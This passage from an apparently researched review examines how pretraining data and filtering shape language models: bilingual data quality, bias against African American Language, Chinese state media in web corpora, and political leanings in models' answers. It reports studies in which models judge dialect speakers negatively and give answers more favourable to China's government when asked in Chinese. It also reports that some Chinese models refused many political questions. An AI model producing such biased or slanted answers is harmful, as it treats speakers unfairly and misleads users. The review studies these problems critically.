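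Longpre and colleagues used a quality filter to remove real low-quality pages from C4. Removing the worst 9% improved question answering by 2.5%, but removing the worst 54% improved it by only 0.7%. C4 had already gone through rule-based filters, so these results don't show how much of a raw crawl a developer should remove.

### Unequal quality in two languages

Models trained on several languages often do worse in English than models trained on English alone. The usual explanation is that the languages compete for the model's limited capacity. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) tested whether lower-quality text in the second language could also be a cause.

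Researchers trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on mC4 and tested them on six sets of questions about science and common sense. In English, the English-only model averaged 56.3%, and a model trained on equal parts English and French averaged 53.5%. In French, the bilingual model averaged 49.6%, slightly better than the French-only model's 49.0%.

To separate quality from language, the researchers machine-translated two English corpora into French. They used FineWeb-Edu as the high-quality text and English mC4 as the low-quality text. Because a translation has the same content as the original, they could vary language and content independently.

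After 200,000 training steps, a bilingual model trained only on high-quality text scored within one percentage point of an English-only model trained on high-quality text. Mixing high-quality text in one language with low-quality text in the other lowered the English score by about two points on average. After 30,000 steps, even the high-quality bilingual model was 2 to 2.5 points behind in English.

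This is good controlled evidence that a second language need not cost a model much in English. It is weaker evidence that poor quality explains the loss with ordinary text, because translation makes the second language unusually helpful. French FineWeb-Edu teaches the same science as the English version, so a model can use it to answer English questions. The next set of models shows how this matters. All of them trained on English FineWeb-Edu and differed only in their French text:

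| French text | English questions | The same questions in French | French regional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama2, unfiltered | 59.7% | 52.2% | 32.0% |
| RedPajama2, top 10% | 59.7% | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| FineWeb2, no added filter | 60.3% | 53.7% | 31.5% |
| FineWeb2, top 10% | 61.1% | 55.5% | 32.8% |
| FineWeb-Edu, translated | 61.9% | 54.2% | 29.6% |

Filtering the original French text raised the English score by 0.8 points in one corpus and not at all in the other. Translated FineWeb-Edu gave the best English score but the worst on the regional tests. Quality probably explains part of the loss in English, and part comes from how closely the French text matches the English tests.

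The Chinese experiment supports this interpretation. Seto and colleagues translated high-quality Chinese and English corpora into the other language, trained models on the texts, and tested them on Chinese exam questions. A bilingual model trained on the text of Chinese origin scored about one point lower than the best Chinese-only model, but higher than a Chinese-only model trained on translated English. This gives developers a reason to look for good Chinese pages before translating good English ones.

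#### Non-English text in an English system

Including non-English data may also help a model used mainly in English. *Data as Foundation* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that popular filters systematically exclude non-English data that can improve a model's overall performance. The experiments trained models on pairs of images and captions, with the non-English captions translated into English. The benefit might come largely from the images, which show places and objects that are rare on English websites, so the gain from text alone could be smaller.

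There is one hint from text models that pages in other languages can help on English tests. The larger models of Mohri and colleagues did better on such tests without a filter that removed only pages a classifier didn't label as English, so the removed pages must have had something useful in them. Some were probably mislabeled English pages, however, so the experiment can't show how much the other languages contributed.

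### How models handle African American Language

Models can perform poorly when interpreting or continuing text in African American Language (AAL) and can produce unfair judgments of its speakers. These two problems may have different causes.

#### Understanding and continuing the dialect

Before any filtering with Perspective, Welbl and colleagues' model had a loss of 5.53 on AAL tweets and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English (perplexities of about 250 and 120). Filtering with Perspective made predictions worse for both groups, but more so for AAL, which is direct evidence that a toxicity filter can widen the gap. It doesn't show that scarcity caused the original gap, because the version of C4 they started with had already been filtered with C4's word list.

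GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, is a better test because its training text had no toxicity filter, according to the overview by Longpre and colleagues. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that its perplexity was about three times as high on AAL tweets as on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. A large gap can therefore arise without a toxicity filter. It could come from OpenAI's use of Reddit links to choose GPT-2's training pages, from a shortage of AAL on the web, or from more varied spelling, which is harder to predict.

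Xu and colleagues then used four methods to make GPT-2 less toxic after pretraining. One roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. Another method, at its strongest setting, made perplexity on AAL almost 400 times as high as on white-aligned English. That setting would be useless in practice, but the gap also grew at milder settings. People who compared the models' continuations of tweets found that the detoxified models changed the subject more often when the prompt was in AAL.

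This controlled experiment tested correcting models after pretraining, so it can't measure the effect of a pretraining filter. But both methods often depend on the same kind of labelled data. Xu and colleagues blame that data for the gap, partly because labellers who didn't know the dialect mistook it for abuse. A pretraining filter trained on such labels would probably make the same mistake.

#### Judging the speaker

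Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that language models were prejudiced against speakers of AAL even when the text did not mention race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises their finding that the models described people comparatively positively when a prompt said they were African American, but negatively when only the dialect suggested it. The difference was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

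The same problem appears in newer tests. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which ten models chose housing-related adjectives for people who wrote in different varieties of English. The models associated African American Language and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English with the same meaning. The stereotypes differed between the two, so the models weren't simply penalising all non-standard English. They also didn't consistently penalise Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige in Nigeria than Pidgin.

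*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models compared texts in two dialects directly. Such bias could arise when a landlord asks a model to rank applicants' messages, but the study measured the stereotypes that models associate with texts, not real decisions about people.

#### Filtering, scarcity or later training

All these tests of prejudice used finished models, so they show how the models behave but not why. The larger contrast in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is correlated with human feedback but may have other causes, because those models also differed from earlier ones in size and training text.

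After pretraining, developers often use a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, to decide what a language model should learn from. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested reward models on AAL, and *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that these models were about 4% less accurate on AAL on average and often scored other text higher. A language model trained with such a reward model could learn to avoid AAL, however much of it the pretraining corpus contained.

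The gap in understanding most likely has a combination of causes. GPT-2 had a large gap without a toxicity filter, adding a filter to C4 widened a gap, and later correction of GPT-2 also widened the gap. Nobody has measured all three in one model, so it isn't possible to say which matters most.

Filtering is much less clearly to blame for prejudice against AAL speakers. A model can learn a stereotype from what other people write about AAL speakers, and a filter that keeps more AAL would not remove that text. To test this, researchers would need to train models on different amounts of natural AAL and of text that disparages its speakers, then measure the models' judgements before and after later training.

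## Effects on the values and political views models express

After reports that GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary was full of spam, the political scientist Victor Shih replied that this is "what you get" when you try not to train on Chinese state media. An article reproduced on Language Log calls the remark half a joke, but it has a serious point. Most of the Chinese text that developers can easily get is either official writing or spam, so removing the spam may leave a more official corpus. GPT-4o's vocabulary is consistent with this, since two of the few very long Chinese tokens that don't come from spam are "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China".

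A model's expressed values are patterns in its answers to survey, moral or political questions. They are separate from its factual knowledge and its refusals. "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" tests whether the model knows that he was a Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, while "Was it right to imprison him?" calls for a judgement. A refusal to answer either question doesn't reveal what the model would otherwise have said.

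It can be hard to tell whether a model knows nothing about a subject or its developer trained it to avoid the subject. For example, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote a Chinese model that wrongly described Liu as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

### What removing spam does to the official share

Suppose a crawl has 100 Chinese pages, of which 30 are spam, 10 are official and 60 are neither. Removing the spam leaves 70 pages and raises the official share from 10% to about 14%, although the number of official pages stays the same. In general:

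new share = old share × (retention rate of official pages / retention rate of all pages)

This increase probably matters less than it seems to. Ordinary pages still outnumber official ones six to one, and lottery adverts contain few political opinions that could have balanced those on official pages.

Suppose a crawl contains 10 official pages, 60 ordinary pages and some spam. Removing only the spam would leave an official share of about 14%. A filter that treated official and ordinary pages differently would have a larger effect. If it also removed half of the ordinary pages, perhaps because forum posts are short and informal, the official share would rise to 25%. Censorship can also raise the official share before the crawl. If censors had already deleted 20 of the 60 ordinary pages, removing the spam would leave an official share of 20%.

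### State media in open corpora

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX's 189 million Chinese documents for official text. They used 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Their measure compares five-word sequences. If no sequence occurs twice in a document, the formula is:

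similarity = shared sequences / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of sequences in the two documents. Two articles with 500 sequences each that share 100 of them score 0.2, the minimum for a match. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the match rate ranged from 3% to 24%. A match shows shared wording rather than approval, since a foreign newspaper might quote an official speech to criticise it.

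Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the official wording in the corpus.

*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, on the project's website, reports the highest match rate (2.1%) for CulturaX documents that came from mC4. CulturaX's other source, OSCAR, originally had much more spam, so the result fits the idea that a corpus with less spam has a higher share of official content. The evidence is weak, though, because CulturaX's developers filtered both sources again and the sources started with different pages.

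Counting pages by website gives much lower figures. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for the sites of state media outlets in FineWeb and FineWeb2. Their definition includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These outlets supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages and 1.0% of the Russian ones. China's own outlets supplied only 419,000 non-English pages, equal to less than 0.1% of the number of Mandarin documents in FineWeb2. Official text copied by other sites probably explains much of the difference from the 1.64% in CulturaX.

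State media make up a far larger share of the text in some small languages, including 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. About 59% of the Uyghur state media pages came from outlets rated as government-controlled. That category includes Radio Free Asia, a US government-funded outlet that has published in Uyghur, so the figure doesn't measure only Chinese official text.

The English data show how the balance can change when one kind of publisher leaves. Li and colleagues report the first two rows of this table, and the other two follow from them:

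| English FineWeb | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media, share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets, share of all pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets, share of all pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets take up only slightly more of the corpus than they did in 2013, while independent ones have almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to independent publishers blocking crawlers. Part of the increase in the controlled share comes from applying 2025 ratings to every year, because Voice of America's parent agency moved into the controlled category in those ratings. With 2022 ratings, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

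### Training a model on scripted news

Waight and colleagues tested whether official text changes a model's answers. They gave Llama 2, an open model trained on very little Chinese, extra pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on government-scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary documents from CulturaX. They then gave every version the same training in following English instructions.

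After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, a model answered questions in Chinese about China more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted state media or on CulturaX documents also made answers more favourable, but less so. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the CulturaX version answered yes. The version trained on unscripted state media answered no and described a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

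This is good evidence that official text can change the views a model expresses, and that its wording matters as well as its subject. It can't show how much a spam filter changes those views, because all the extra text in the main condition was official, compared with 1.64% of CulturaX, and the model was trained on it near the end of training, when text tends to have more influence. Measuring the filter's effect would require training models from scratch on the same crawl with and without the spam, then comparing their political answers, and no one appears to have done this.

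The training data of commercial models appears to include official Chinese text. Waight and colleagues gave several models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of such text. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese training text shapes Chinese answers, a model should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked models the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that judges could compare them in one language and choose the more favourable one. The table also includes a newer result from *Model Audit*, on the project's website. If language made no difference, every figure in the table would be about 50%.

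| Model answering questions about China | Judge | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Nine research assistants | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Panel of language models | 59% |

On questions that weren't about China, the research assistants chose the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, close to chance. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party.

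The newer audit tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, on 828 questions about six countries. When answering in Chinese, all nine were more favourable about Chinese leaders and institutions. The audit doesn't cover the newest models of late 2026.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has a small gap between languages because its English answers are already very favourable to China. In a separate comparison between models, its odds of giving the more favourable answer were about 40 times those of the average model, so a judge would choose its answer over an average model's about 98% of the time. The gap between languages is therefore a poor measure of how favourable a model is overall.

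Refusals complicate these comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in at least one language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. The original method sent refusals to the judge, who usually preferred the other answer, so a refusal in Chinese could look like a less favourable opinion. *Model Audit* improves on this by excluding the refused questions, but those may be the ones on which the answers would have differed most.

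The percentages also measure how often answers differ, not by how much, so a model can be slightly more favourable nearly every time and still rarely write anything that readers would call propaganda. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions. But when *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rated answers individually, it classed only 2.4% of R1's answers in traditional Chinese as propaganda (29 answers), compared with 1.6% (19 answers) for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. That difference could be due to chance.

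State media may not be the only cause of the language gap. Even without government influence, people writing in Chinese may describe China more favourably than people writing in English do. Consistent with this, training Llama 2 on ordinary documents from CulturaX also made it more favourable to China.

Waight and colleagues compared models' answers about governments in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, the two were about equal or the local-language answers were slightly less favourable. National pride alone wouldn't produce this pattern. But countries with less press freedom also differ in other ways, such as how much text their people publish online, so the comparison doesn't prove that media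 control is the cause.

### Censorship, company policy and later training

If a chatbot never repeats a Chinese blogger's criticism of a mayor, pretraining filters are only one possible cause. A filter such as a word list or quality classifier may have removed the post from the corpus, or a censor may have deleted it before a crawler could save it. The model may also have read the post but learned in later training to answer as officials would, or the company may block the chatbot's answers about the mayor. The user sees much the same result in each case.

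Pan and Xu tried to separate the effects of training data from those of company policy. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, many on subjects the government censors. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 60% (BaiChuan), about 36% (DeepSeek), 32% (Ernie Bot) and 10% (ChatGLM) of the questions. The models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%.

The models refused somewhat less often in English, but the differences between Chinese and foreign models were much larger, which suggests that gaps in Chinese text were not the main reason for the refusals. The Chinese models also refused less often on 30 less sensitive topics, so they weren't simply worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four, was released before China's 2023 rules on generative AI took effect. Those rules require companies to uphold "core socialist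 values" and to pass a security assessment before offering many services to the public.

Company policy is therefore a better explanation than training data for most of the refusals. It may not explain the favourable answers, which are a different behaviour. American companies aren't subject to the same rules at home, yet their models also favour China's government more in Chinese.

Policy can also affect models' views through the filters. In a report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, China's internet regulator said that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict crawling rules. The *ChineseWebText* reviewers counted politically sensitive statements as toxic, so a filter built to their standard would remove criticism along with abuse. Comparing models by country therefore can't separate the effects of filtering from those of policy. *Large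 language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) similarly notes that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules.

### Whether quality filters favour Western or official views

Quality filters could plausibly change the values that models express. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the example texts used to train a quality classifier reflect and reinforce its developers' values. A classifier trained on English educational text could favour Western views, and one trained on formal Chinese writing could favour official views. No published ablation appears to test either prediction by filtering for educational or Wikipedia-like text and then measuring the model's values.

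The closest evidence concerns the American left-right divide in English text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify samples from several corpora by political leaning. In Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus for Olmo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1. In Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered corpus for a later stage of pretraining, the ratio was 1.66 to 1. Politically engaged documents made up 6.0% of the Dolma 3 sample and 4.9% of the Dolmino 3 sample.

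The more strictly selected corpus had slightly less political text and almost the same left-right balance. The two corpora also draw on different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The left-right scale would also miss a shift from local customs to Western ones.

Ceron and colleagues then compared corpora with models on eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration. A corpus's stance on an issue is:

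stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 80 documents support a larger welfare state and 20 oppose it, the stance is 0.6. The stances of models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88, but the pretraining corpora also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model's stances would therefore correlate strongly even with a corpus it wasn't trained on, so the 0.88 correlation is weak evidence about whether choosing a different corpus would change the model's views.

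For Chinese, the prediction about official views depends on whether classifiers keep official pages more often than others. If a classifier keeps 10% of all pages but 20% of official ones, the official share doubles. The *ChineseWebText* classifier learned partly from news articles, so it might well give higher scores to text in the style of official news. Researchers could check this without training a model by searching both the full corpus and the part that the classifier scored highest, using the same search as Waight and colleagues.

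### How stable the answers are

Many studies measure a model's values by giving it surveys written for people. These surveys have no right answers, unlike tests of cultural knowledge such as CulturalBench. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) gave 12 models ten questions on subjects such as religion, abortion and trust in other people. It placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by their people's answers. One axis runs from valuing survival to valuing self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values.

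Ten of the twelve models were on the self-expression side, in line with earlier findings that models resemble people in Western, English-speaking countries. The other two refused too many questions to be placed. The ten included four models from the Chinese developers of Qwen and Yi, so the lean isn't confined to models from Western companies. The study doesn't show whether the lean comes from web text, quality filters or later training.

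The exact positions are much less reliable. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far apart as some countries are. Nguyen and Ahmad compared this kind of noise with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The ratio is the sum of two standard deviations divided by a third. The first two measure how much one model's answers varied when the team repeated a question and when it reworded the instructions. The third measures how much the different models' average answers varied. If these are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 points, the ratio is 1.25, and a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the average model. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, or 42%.

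A model can have a high ratio without answering at random. If every model gives nearly the same answer, the denominator is very small, and even a little noise produces a high ratio. The shared Western lean can therefore be real even though the differences between models are often unreliable.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) used the World Values Survey in three languages and found that the choice of survey method can make a model's values look closer to people's, or further from them, than they are. A model can also match people's average answers without reproducing how those answers are related. For example, it might match a country's averages on religion and abortion but show no connection between the two. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) questions whether cultural alignment is a stable property of a model.

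These findings are a good reason to distrust a small shift in survey scores after a filter change. They are less of a problem for the comparisons between Chinese and English, where the differences went in the same direction across many questions and models.

### Whether later training overrides the corpus

Even if filters change a base model's values, later training might replace them. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked open models from Alibaba and Meta through that training. Fine-tuning on example answers generally established the models' values, and preference training afterwards rarely changed them much.

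Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how easily later training can reverse a preference. They took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. The resulting models sided with Democrats anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every copy back to the middle, but preference training on an even mixture left most of the original lean in place.

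This supports the view that developers can deliberately override a political lean. But the leans in this experiment came from earlier fine-tuning, not from billions of web pages, and the results were clearest for questions the training covered. Ordinary later training may not have the same effect. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished versions, and Llama 2 remained more favourable to China's government after ordinary instruction training.

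The gap between Chinese and English answers in commercial models also remained after whatever later training their developers used. This doesn't prove that pretraining caused the gap, because later training can also differ between languages. If most of that training is in English, for example, it may change English answers more than Chinese ones, leaving the influence of the Chinese corpus easier to see.
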